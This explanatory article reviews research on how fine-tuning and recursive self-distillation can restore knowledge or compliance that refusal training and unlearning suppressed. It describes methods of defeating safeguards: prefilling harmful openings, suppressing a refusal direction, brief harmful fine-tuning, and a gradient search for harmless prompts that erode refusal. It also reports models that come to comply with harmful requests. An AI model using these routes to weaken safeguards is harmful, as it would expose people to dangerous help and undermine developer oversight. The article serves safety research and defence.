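# How training on refusals and safe outputs can bring back knowledge a language model was trained to withhold

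## What refusal training and unlearning do to a model

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. It gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. That text usually includes things the developer does not want the model to pass on, such as laboratory methods for making a virus more dangerous or techniques for breaking into a computer network. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning, a more ambitious method, is further training intended to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest.

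Training usually continues after refusal training or unlearning. Developers update their models, customers fine-tune them on their own data, and other developers train new models on their answers. Some of this later training can bring withheld knowledge back, even when the data are harmless, and even when they consist of the model's own refusals. "Re-learning" can mean that a model becomes willing to say what it already knew, that knowledge suppressed by earlier training becomes usable again, or that the model learns something it did not know before. An experiment that demonstrates one of these does not necessarily demonstrate the others, and which of them are possible depends on what the original safeguard did to the model.

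### Fine-tuning and its loss

Refusal training and unlearning both work by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more selective dataset. In the supervised form, each example pairs a prompt x with a response y that the model should learn to give. A single number, the loss, measures how improbable the model finds that response:

L(θ) = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

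Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and yₜ is the t-th token of the text. The factor mₜ is 1 for a token that counts towards the loss and 0 for one that does not. A token that counts adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training changes the weights slightly to lower the sum, which makes the response more probable the next time the prompt appears. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models for code, uses the same formula divided by the number of tokens that count, and notes that every response token counts in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

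The prompt's tokens usually do not count towards the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to answer the user, not to predict the user's question, and that a loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the Bielik language model's developers excluded the prompt's tokens too, along with the control tokens (the markers that structure a conversation). The prompt stays in the model's context, so it still shapes every prediction.

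Suppose a training example consists of a dangerous question and a polite refusal. Only the refusal contributes to the loss. The dangerous answer becomes less likely only because probabilities must add up to one, so making the refusal more likely makes other responses less likely overall. No term in the loss depends on whether the weights still store the answer.

### Refusal training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional refusal training as dividing prompts into safe ones, which the model should fully comply with, and unsafe ones, which it should decline. The simplest way to teach this is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals.

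Developers can also train on preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. If the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is the real answer, the unwanted text does enter the loss. But the model is trained only to rank the refusal above the answer, which it can learn to do without losing any information.

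Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, set out a more elaborate procedure in two stages. The first is supervised. The developers attach the written safety policy to a prompt, have a reasoning model consult the policy and answer, and discard unsafe answers with the help of a judge model. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on what remains, so that the trained model learns to reason about a policy that is no longer in front of it. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and a reward determines which of them become more likely. Under the older scheme the reward depended on whether the model correctly refused. OpenAI replaced this, for GPT-5, with a reward for safe completions, which are answers that help as far as the policy allows:

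r = h · s

The helpfulness score h and the safety score s both run from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. As an illustration, a bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2, while a cautious overview that stays within the policy might have s = 1 and h = 0.7, for a reward of 0.7. The model therefore gets the most reward by disclosing as much useful information as the policy permits, rather than by refusing.

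### How much information a safe output carries

A safe output is any response that the developer's policy permits, including refusals, safe completions and ordinary harmless answers. These differ greatly in what a reader or another model could learn from them.

A flat refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" indicates that the request violated a policy but contains no facts about the subject of the request. The refusals that Yuan and colleagues want contain somewhat more information, because they include a short reason and a constructive alternative.

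A safe completion gives general information about the restricted subject without the operational detail. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, a model asked about the most effective strategies of car thieves may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. The line between a safe completion and a refusal is not sharp. When asked for the exact electrical specifications to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, GPT-5 declined to give numbers but named the relevant fire-safety standards, explained which values to request from the manufacturer, and offered a circuit template with symbols in place of figures.

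An ordinary harmless answer can contain the most information of any safe output, because nothing is withheld. It can cover any topic the policy allows, whether cake recipes or undergraduate microbiology. Knowing that a dataset contains only safe outputs is therefore little help in judging how much a model could learn from it. The dataset could be a thousand flat refusals or a thousand complete answers about cell culture.

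### Unlearning

Unlearning begins with a division of data. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds the data whose influence should stay. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, state the ideal precisely: the unlearned model should behave like a model trained from the start on the retain set alone. Retraining a large model for every deletion would cost far too much, so practical methods take the existing model and fine-tune it towards that ideal. Most of them minimise a sum of two parts:

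L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The forget term is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain term is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In the plainest version this amounts to raising the ordinary prediction loss on one dataset while holding it down on the other. Three methods recur in the experiments:

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, moving the weights so that its text becomes less probable.
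- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each forget-set text as a rejected response and pushes its probability below what the original model gave it, with a push that fades as the probability falls.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, steering them towards a random target on forget-set text and keeping them close to the original on retain-set text.

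Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from a model. Their forget sets were research papers from PubMed for biology and documents from GitHub for computer security. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but did not use them because a retain set too similar to the forget set can reteach the model what the forget term is removing. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also uses hazard-related papers and documents as forget sets and Wikitext as the retain set.

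The ideal of a retrained model fits this case only loosely. A developer removing a deleted user's records knows exactly which data to leave out, but nobody has a complete list of the pretraining documents that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology. The forget set is therefore a sample of the subject, and developers hope the removal generalises to the rest of it.

One method between refusal training and unlearning is to replace every answer in a forget set with "I don't know" and fine-tune the model on the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) classes this as safety training, not unlearning, because it teaches the model a different reply and does not try to remove the influence of the original data. The distinction is about method and purpose, so a method classed as unlearning may still fail to remove that influence. Making a text improbable also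 changes the model's output, and Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish information that training has erased from information it has only suppressed.

### Knowing and answering

A model knows a fact, in the sense used here, if its weights store the information, whether or not it shows in ordinary use. For any given fact, a model may know it and state it when asked, know it but not state it, or not know it. Stored information that does not show is called latent knowledge. Refusal training acts on a separate property, willingness, which is how readily the model complies with a request.

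Yuan and colleagues asked o3, an OpenAI model with traditional refusal training, for the same pyrotechnics specifications in two wordings. The model supplied them when the wording was neutral and refused when it was more suspicious. Its knowledge cannot have changed between the two prompts, so it still had the knowledge when it refused.

A model can also withhold knowledge without refusing. After unlearning, it may try to answer a question and get it wrong, even though the information is still in its weights. From the outside, this looks just like ignorance, as an example with a harmless invented fact shows.

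Suppose a researcher invents a clockmaker, Edda Tolliver, who kept a tortoise named Marzipan. She takes three identical models and fine-tunes the first and second on this fact. She then trains the second to reply "I don't know" to questions about Tolliver. When she asks each model for the tortoise's name, the first answers "Marzipan" and the second answers "I don't know". The third also answers "I don't know", unless it makes something up. The second model may still store the name even though it gives the same reply as the third, which never saw the fact and so can't store it.

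A single question cannot tell the cases apart, even in a different format. If she had used gradient ascent instead of the "I don't know" training, the model might have answered "Pebble", but a model that had never heard of Tolliver could also guess that. If she offers four names to choose from, a model that knows nothing will still pick Marzipan about one time in four. She needs tests for latent knowledge, such as reading the model's activations or checking what it produces after brief further training. If she trains on the names of other people's pets, leaving Marzipan out of the data, and one model then reliably produces "Marzipan", the name must have come from its weights.

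This reasoning works only if the fact is invented, because she could never be sure that a real fact was absent from the "ignorant" model's pretraining data. Yoon and colleagues use a dataset called TOFU, which applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors.

### What the benchmarks measure

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests a model's knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Li and colleagues built it from 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. They call it a proxy because the questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the truly hazardous material, rather than weapon designs. They score whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a model that would refuse the question in conversation still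 gets a score.

This makes the score depend much less on a model's willingness to answer. According to the paper, a low score means that models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", though the paper acknowledges that a model may know more than its output probabilities reveal. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the separate facts into a working plan.

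*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's willingness to fulfil unsafe requests. It contains 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 categories, and uses a small language model fine-tuned on human judgements to classify each response as fulfilment or refusal based on its content. A response that opens with an apology but then gives substantial help counts as fulfilment, and one that opens with "Sure" but then gives nothing useful counts as refusal. The classifier has no answer key, so confident but mistaken instructions may well count as fulfilment, and a model that lacks the knowledge to help can appear cautious.

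StrongREJECT has a similar purpose but a finer scale. It contains 313 prompts in six categories of harm, and a judge model scores the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1 (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*). Higher scores on SORRY-Bench or StrongREJECT after further training are good evidence that a model has become more compliant, but poor evidence that it has learned or recovered anything. A higher WMDP score after unlearning is evidence about the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model recovered that knowledge or learned it anew.

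### Four training set-ups

Experiments on bringing back withheld knowledge differ in which model they train and on what data. Some use distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given extra context, such as a word of praise. Yoon and colleagues study benign relearning, in which unlearned content returns after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it. In the remaining experiments, the safeguarded model supplies the training data for a different model.

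| Set-up | State before the training | Training data | What could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained on its own safe answers | Refuses, but may know the material | Its own refusals and other safe outputs | Willingness |
| An unlearned model trained on harmless data | Fails questions about the forget set | Harmless text without the forgotten content | Suppressed knowledge may become usable |
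| A second model trained on a safeguarded model's answers | Has its own knowledge, perhaps with gaps | The safeguarded model's harmless answers | The second model may learn new things, or make better use of what it has |
| A fresh student trained on an unlearned teacher | Stores no knowledge yet | The teacher's outputs or token probabilities | New learning only, since the student has nothing to recover |

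## Why refusal training leaves knowledge in place

As a chat model reads a prompt, each layer of the network updates the activations. By the last token of the prompt, these usually carry information about whether the request is harmful, and they determine the probabilities for the first token of the response. If training has made "I" far more likely than "Sure" after harmful prompts, the response to one will probably open with something like "I cannot". Those words then influence every later prediction until the refusal is complete.

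None of these steps requires the model to lose the information that the user asked for. Later training can also disturb one step without affecting the others. A model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, detect it but still open with "Sure", or open with an apology and then answer the question.

### A safeguard a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mostly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained base models, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

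To see where in a response the two versions of a model differ, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each token position k:

Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v at position k, and q(v) is the probability that the base model gives it. Both models receive the same prompt and the same k − 1 preceding tokens of the response. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Qi and colleagues used harmful answers as the responses, so after the first position both models were predicting the next token of a partly written harmful answer.

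Some invented probabilities show how the measure behaves. The table treats all the less likely tokens as one.

| Position in the harmful answer | Next token | Safety-trained model, p | Base model, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "I" | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| First | "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| First | Any other | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Tenth | "the" | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Tenth | "a" | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Tenth | Any other | 0.10 | 0.10 |

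With natural logarithms, the divergence at the first position is 0.95 · log(9.5) + 0.01 · log(0.025) + 0.04 · log(0.08), or about 2.0. At the tenth position it is about 0.001. In this example, safety training has changed how the model starts, but once nine tokens of the harmful answer are in place, the model continues almost exactly as the base model would. Qi and colleagues measured the same general pattern, with much higher divergence at the first few tokens than later.

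They also tested how much the opening words of a response affect the rest of it. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its response with "I cannot", the figure fell to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The base model had received no safety training, but it had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on declining. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured effect by making a few opening words more likely. When the researchers instead started the chat models' responses with part of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as that part got longer. The chat models could still produce the harmful material, and had avoided it mostly because they normally began with a refusal.

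Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training process. People who write example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer and then change course, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't teach the model what to do partway through one. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly all its responses to harmful prompts with a refusal, it rarely begins a harmful answer and so is rarely penalized for how it would continue. The researchers addressed this by adding training examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. With these examples, training also changed the models' behavior on later tokens and made them more resistant to several common attacks.

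The concentration on early tokens also helps explain why further training can undo refusal so quickly. A safety-trained model assigns very low probability to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but much higher probability to the later ones. Training on harmful answers therefore makes the strongest corrections at the start of the response, where the refusal would be. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-answer pairs and measured how often it gave harmful responses to test instructions. The rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates could hardly have taught the model the subject matter of hundreds of other harmful requests, so most of the increase must have come from weakened refusal.

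These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the result depends on how their developers trained them. It may not hold in the same form for models that reason about a safety policy before answering, or for models trained to give safe completions, which have no standard opening phrase.

### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each of them one direction closely tied to refusal. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers suppressed this direction, and refused harmless ones when they strengthened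 it. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Suppressing a direction uses no new training text, so it cannot teach a model new facts. Any accurate information the altered models gave must already have been in their weights. However, the study's safety classifier tested only whether responses were harmful, not whether they were correct.

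Later studies found several features that contribute to refusal. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that these features did not work as backups in the four chat models they tested, because suppressing a single direction still caused a sharp rise in harmful responses. They call such a safeguard fail-open, since a partial failure leads to compliance. A fail-closed safeguard would keep refusing after losing one of its parts.

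Researchers tried to make refusals harder to disable by training in rounds. In each round, they identified a direction that the model's refusals depended on, blocked it along with all those from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse without them. Across five models and six kinds of hostile prompt, the average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. On Llama3-8B, suppressing all ten directions found in training raised the success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, for which each round blocked only the newest direction, suppressing all ten raised it to 97%.

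The redundancy has limits. Only five of the ten directions were noticeably active when Llama3-8B read harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds produced mechanisms their method can't detect. The advantage over the best competing defence, 1.6% against 2.1%, narrowly missed statistical significance. Hostile prompts succeeded less often against Llama3-8B than against the other four models, but it still gave harmful responses in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases when its response already began with words of agreement. A model can evidently have several independent ways of starting a refusal and still have a safeguard that covers only the first few tokens of its response. Hostile prompts also do not change the weights, so resistance to them does not show that redundant refusal would survive more fine-tuning.

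To train this defence, Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful prompts paired with the model's own refusals, and 4,700 harmless prompts, most of them paired with its own helpful answers. On Gemma2-2B, training on the model's own responses gave an attack success rate 46.8% lower than training on fixed responses from other sources. Training on a model's own refusals can therefore make it safer, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw harmful compliance rise over repeated rounds of self-distillation on safe answers, which they call progressive misalignment.

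### What happens to stored facts

If refusal training removed knowledge, we would expect it to change the places where a model stores facts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such changes by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including refusal training.

Their method starts from a pair of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model labels each statement true or false. The researchers then run the false statement again, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with those from the true statement. If the model's answer moves towards "true", that location carries information about the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the model handles the fact.

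For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base model and the fully post-trained model were almost the same, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always had the expected effect, so the old representations still worked. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training also added new representations. The refusal direction, however, differed clearly between the two models.

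The statements were about cities, the sizes of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and similar topics. Models are not trained to refuse questions on these topics, so the study is only indirect evidence about hazardous knowledge. But its result is what one would expect, because the training loss does not reward forgetting.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what remains inside a model after its refusals have collapsed. They fine-tuned three models that can write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, each on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested them on harmful requests related to computer security.

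| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.08% | 98.48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.25% | 96.97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.81% | 97.47% |

Tian and colleagues trained probes to test whether the fine-tuned models still registered that a request was harmful. A probe is a simple classifier, which here used the activations at one layer to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. They used 300 requests of each kind and trained separate probes for each model before and after fine-tuning. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the late layers, the AUC stayed above 0.97 for all three models, even though they now complied with nearly every harmful request.

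Tian and colleagues point out that each probe was new, so the result shows that the information can still be decoded but does not prove that the original safety mechanism survived unchanged. They also found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had turned by an average of 54.4 degrees across five models after the harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that something did change. A probe trained on the original model might have done much worse on the altered one. Successful decoding also does not show that the model uses the information, since a probe may pick up differences in topic or phrasing that do not affect whether the model refuses.

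The probes also measure only whether the model recognises that a request is harmful. Evidence about whether it knows how to carry out the request comes from its behaviour. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three different sets of 300 harmful examples, two about computer security and one general. The general set weakened the model's refusal of harmful coding requests the most on all three of their benchmarks. If the fine-tuning had worked by teaching the model to write malicious code, the computer security sets should have had the larger effect. A general increase in the model's willingness to comply explains the pattern better.

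The success rates do not measure how good the answers were, because a judge model scored responses from 1 to 5 and any score of 3 or more counted as a success. This included responses that engaged with the request without clearly severe harm. In the controls, after the harmful fine-tuning, five models fully refused an average of 58.95% of safe requests that sound dangerous, up from 4.34%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the training simply switched refusal off. It may instead have left the models often refusing the wrong requests.

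Harmful fine-tuning can evidently stop a refusing start from keeping the rest of a response safe. After fine-tuning on one of the computer-security sets, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still gave a high probability to a refusing start on many requests. For 22 of the 32 requests where that probability was above 0.9, the model began its response with a refusal and then supplied harmful content. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, by contrast, a refusing start was enough to keep even a base model mostly safe.

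The defence that Tian and colleagues propose, SafeHold, therefore protects both. It is for companies that fine-tune models on data supplied by customers. The company keeps eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal of its own, and adds two terms to the training loss at every update:

L = L_data + 0.6 · L_anchor + 1.0 · L_path

L_data is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_anchor is the KL divergence between the current model and the original at the first response token, averaged over the eight prompts. L_path is the usual prediction loss on every token of the standard refusal. With both L_anchor and L_path, average attack success across five models and three benchmarks was 23.05%, compared with 95.08% for undefended fine-tuning and 52.03% for the original models. When the researchers kept L_anchor but trained on only the first token of the refusal, the average was 61.68%, so training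 on the later tokens contributed a great deal to the defense.

SafeHold works only if the company controls the training, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download. It is also sensitive to its settings. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, halving the weight on L_path raised the average success rate from 34.75% to 69.65%, and doubling the original weight raised the rate to 59.19%.

### Refusal loss after ordinary fine-tuning

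The fine-tuning experiments described so far used openly harmful training data, but refusal can also weaken when a customer fine-tunes a model on ordinary material. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, an earlier paper by Qi and other colleagues first released in 2023, drew attention to both problems. It reported that ten adversarial examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently unsafe. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission, the 2023 paper also found that widely used instruction data such as Alpaca, a set of everyday requests with helpful answers, could weaken a model's safeguards. He and colleagues (2024) found that some parts of such harmless datasets do far more damage than others. Researchers trying to defeat safeguards with harmless-looking data have sharply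 lowered models' safety scores, which suggests that refusal depends on features of the training text besides whether its content is dangerous.

The anonymous submission traces part of the problem to the original safety training. The researchers started from base models so that they could choose the safety data. They trained some models on safety examples that resembled the data of a later fine-tuning task, and others on examples that did not. They then fine-tuned the models on four tasks, two of them harmless and two meant to damage the safeguards. Attack success rates were up to 10.33% higher for models whose safety data resembled the later task. The submission's explanation is that a safeguard learned from a narrow range of examples weakens more easily when later training covers the same range. If so, how much refusal a model loses depends on its original safety training as well as on the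 customer's fine-tuning data.

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether ordinary fine-tuning destroys a model's safety behaviour or only displaces it. They fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions and responses written by people, and compared each model's loss on each of 330 harmful test examples before and after fine-tuning. The losses were strongly correlated (0.85 to 0.99, depending on the model and fine-tuning method), so the examples to which a model assigned the lowest probability before fine-tuning were largely the same ones afterwards. On harmless datasets the correlations varied widely, from −0.47 to 0.86. Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it.

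The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though the model had become more likely to produce all of them. A loss computed over a whole text can also hide a large change in its first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues found most of the effect of safety training. Average losses partly address the first problem. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the loss on harmful examples fell only from 8.54 to 8.09, while the loss on Dolly fell from 1.95 to 1.24.

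Bach and colleagues also propose a way to repair the damage, using forget and retain sets as in unlearning. It raises the loss on harmful examples while letting the loss on harmless ones rise by no more than a small fixed amount. They report that this reduces harmful responses without making the model less useful. That a small repair works is consistent with their view that the original safeguard was still there to recover. But it could also work because refusal is easy to teach again, as the original safeguard's depth of only a few tokens would suggest.

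## What happens when a model is trained on its own safe answers

Training a model on its own safe answers can make it safer, but it can also make it comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a customer's harmless data can weaken refusal, so a developer might expect the model's own refusals to be the safest training material. They have no foreign style for the model to drift towards, and they show exactly the behaviour the developer wants to keep. Coalson and Hong trained models on their own refusals, which made them safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also started from a model's own safe answers, but one of the models in their main experiment ended up complying with 97% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. Most of the difference comes from the procedure around the answers, especially where the training targets come from.

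### Self-distillation and its two losses

In self-distillation, the teacher is given extra text, such as an instruction, a worked example or a reaction to an answer. The student is trained to match the teacher's predictions without that text. Developers use this to make the effect of a prompt permanent. For example, if a model writes better code when given a hint, self-distillation can train it to write that way without the hint.

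For a prompt x, extra text f and a response y, the two sets of next-token probabilities at position t are:

Student: Sₜ = p(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Teacher: Tₜ = p(· | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use two losses, which differ in who writes the response and in the direction of the KL divergence:

On-policy: L_on = average, over responses y written by the student, of Σₜ KL(Sₜ ‖ Tₜ)

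Off-policy: L_off = average, over responses y written by the teacher, of Σₜ KL(Tₜ ‖ Sₜ)

The on-policy loss weights each token by the student's probability, so it mainly penalises tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. The off-policy loss weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Both losses treat the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the model ignore the extra text, which would move the teacher's probabilities toward the student's.

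Some invented probabilities for the first token of a response to a harmful request show what the losses reward:

| Opening | Student | Teacher, with the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry" | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| "Thanks" | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The on-policy loss at this position is about 0.07 and the off-policy loss is about 0.11. Both reach zero when the student's column matches the teacher's, which in this example requires fewer apologies, many more responses that open with thanks, and slightly fewer that open with "Sure".

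### The recursive loop

A developer could run this once, with a fixed copy of the original model as the teacher. In recursive self-distillation the teacher changes as well. Each step of the loop goes as follows:

1. The current model generates one response to the next training prompt, with the extra text in its context (off-policy) or without it (on-policy).
2. The training code computes the loss on the tokens of that response and updates the weights once.
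3. The updated model becomes both student and teacher for the next prompt.

With 20 training prompts, one pass through the data involves 20 updates and 20 changes of teacher.

When the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, the student has a fixed target and nothing more to learn once it matches the teacher. When the teacher changes with the student, the loss measures only how much the extra text alters the current model's predictions. The loss is therefore zero for any model that the extra text does not affect, including one that refuses everything and one that complies with everything. SafeHold has a KL term that ties the model to its original behaviour, but this loss has no such term.

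The training data also change and may not stay safe. A safe model generates the responses for the first pass, but the updated model generates all later ones. If the model starts to comply with the training prompts, it trains on its own harmful answers from then on.

### Progressive misalignment

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the loop on two open models with 14 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. They had another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, write 20 harmful prompts about weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm, and confirmed that both models answered all of them safely at the start. Qwen3's answers were nearly all refusals of one or two sentences. Phi-4 more often redirected the request to something harmless, such as advice on protecting passwords when asked how to steal them. A few of its answers were borderline, such as one that declined a request about improvised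 weapons but then discussed household objects that could be used for self-defence.

The extra text was a short cue, the same for every prompt. One cue was "Excellent" and another was "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests. A third, "Do not help with my request", was a control because it should push the model towards refusal. The cue came before the answer in the off-policy runs and after the student's answer in the on-policy runs, as if a user were reacting to it. In the on-policy runs, the teacher then scored the same answer with the cue in its context.

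With "Excellent" and the off-policy loss, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. The owl cue raised Phi-4 to 89%. The increases were smaller with the on-policy loss. Both models reached between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", and Qwen3 reached 73% with the owl cue. Results on StrongREJECT followed the same pattern. With the control cue, scores on both benchmarks fell or stayed close to their starting values. None of the benchmark questions were among the 20 training prompts, so the change extended well beyond the requests used in training.

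These figures come from each run's most harmful checkpoint, the one with the highest combined compliance on a separate set of validation questions. For "Excellent", that was after four to six passes through the data (80 to 120 updates) off-policy and 30 to 50 passes on-policy. The researchers excluded checkpoints at which more than 5% of the outputs were mechanically broken, because a model that trains on its own output for long enough eventually produces nonsense, such as the cue repeated over and over. A developer who stopped the loop at a different point would see a smaller effect. When the models were most compliant, their scores on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval) had not dropped, so a developer who tracked only general capability would have missed the change.

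Fixed one-word cues are artificial, so the researchers also replaced them with comments from a simulated user, generated by a smaller Qwen3 model. They prompted it to act as either an enthusiastic learner or someone who valued practical usefulness, and in both cases to accept refusals and never ask for more. In the on-policy runs, the user praised whatever answer the model had given, which at first meant praising refusals. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. In the off-policy runs, the comment came before the answer, so the user had no refusal to praise. The user instead stated a preference for clear or useful explanations while saying that refusals were welcome, and compliance rose to as much as 64%.

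The simulated users respond positively to everything, so they also praise the first harmful answer, a weakness of the design that the paper acknowledges. Their preference for clear, useful explanations may also push a model towards explaining. Still, many products collect this kind of polite feedback, and someone reading the comments would have no reason to suspect that they could weaken refusal.

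### Harmless prompts, chosen and unchosen

The 20 training prompts in these runs were all harmful requests. To find out how much that mattered, the researchers replaced some of them with random harmless prompts, such as a question about the number of days in a leap year. The table shows SORRY-Bench compliance (%) with "Excellent" as the cue.

| Training prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
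|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88.3 | 48.6 | 99.3 | 79.3 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 83.6 | 48.1 | 93.5 | 98.3 |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 71.7 | 14.0 | 89.6 | 74.9 |

Compliance fell in only one of the twelve cases. The columns show that five harmful prompts among 20 are usually enough, and that mixing in ordinary harmless questions is a poor defence. The learning rates and the number of passes varied between runs, so we cannot tell how much protection each extra harmless prompt gives.

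In preliminary runs on random harmless prompts alone, Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw no rise in harmful compliance. They then searched for harmless prompts that would cause one. Their search uses a set of harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer y⁺ from a model that the loop had already made unsafe and a safe answer y⁻ from the original model. It defines a score for the current model:

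J(θ) = average over harmful requests of [ log p(y⁺) / |y⁺| − log p(y⁻) / |y⁻| ]

Here |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. J rises as compliant answers become more likely relative to safe ones. For each harmless prompt in a large pool, the researchers computed the change in weights, Δθ, that one self-distillation step on it would produce, and estimated its effect on J:

s = ∇J(θ) · Δθ

A positive s means that training on this harmless prompt should move the weights toward compliance with harmful requests. The researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring prompts, recomputed the scores for the changed model, and repeated the process. They used the harmful requests only to compute the scores and trained only on answers to harmless questions.

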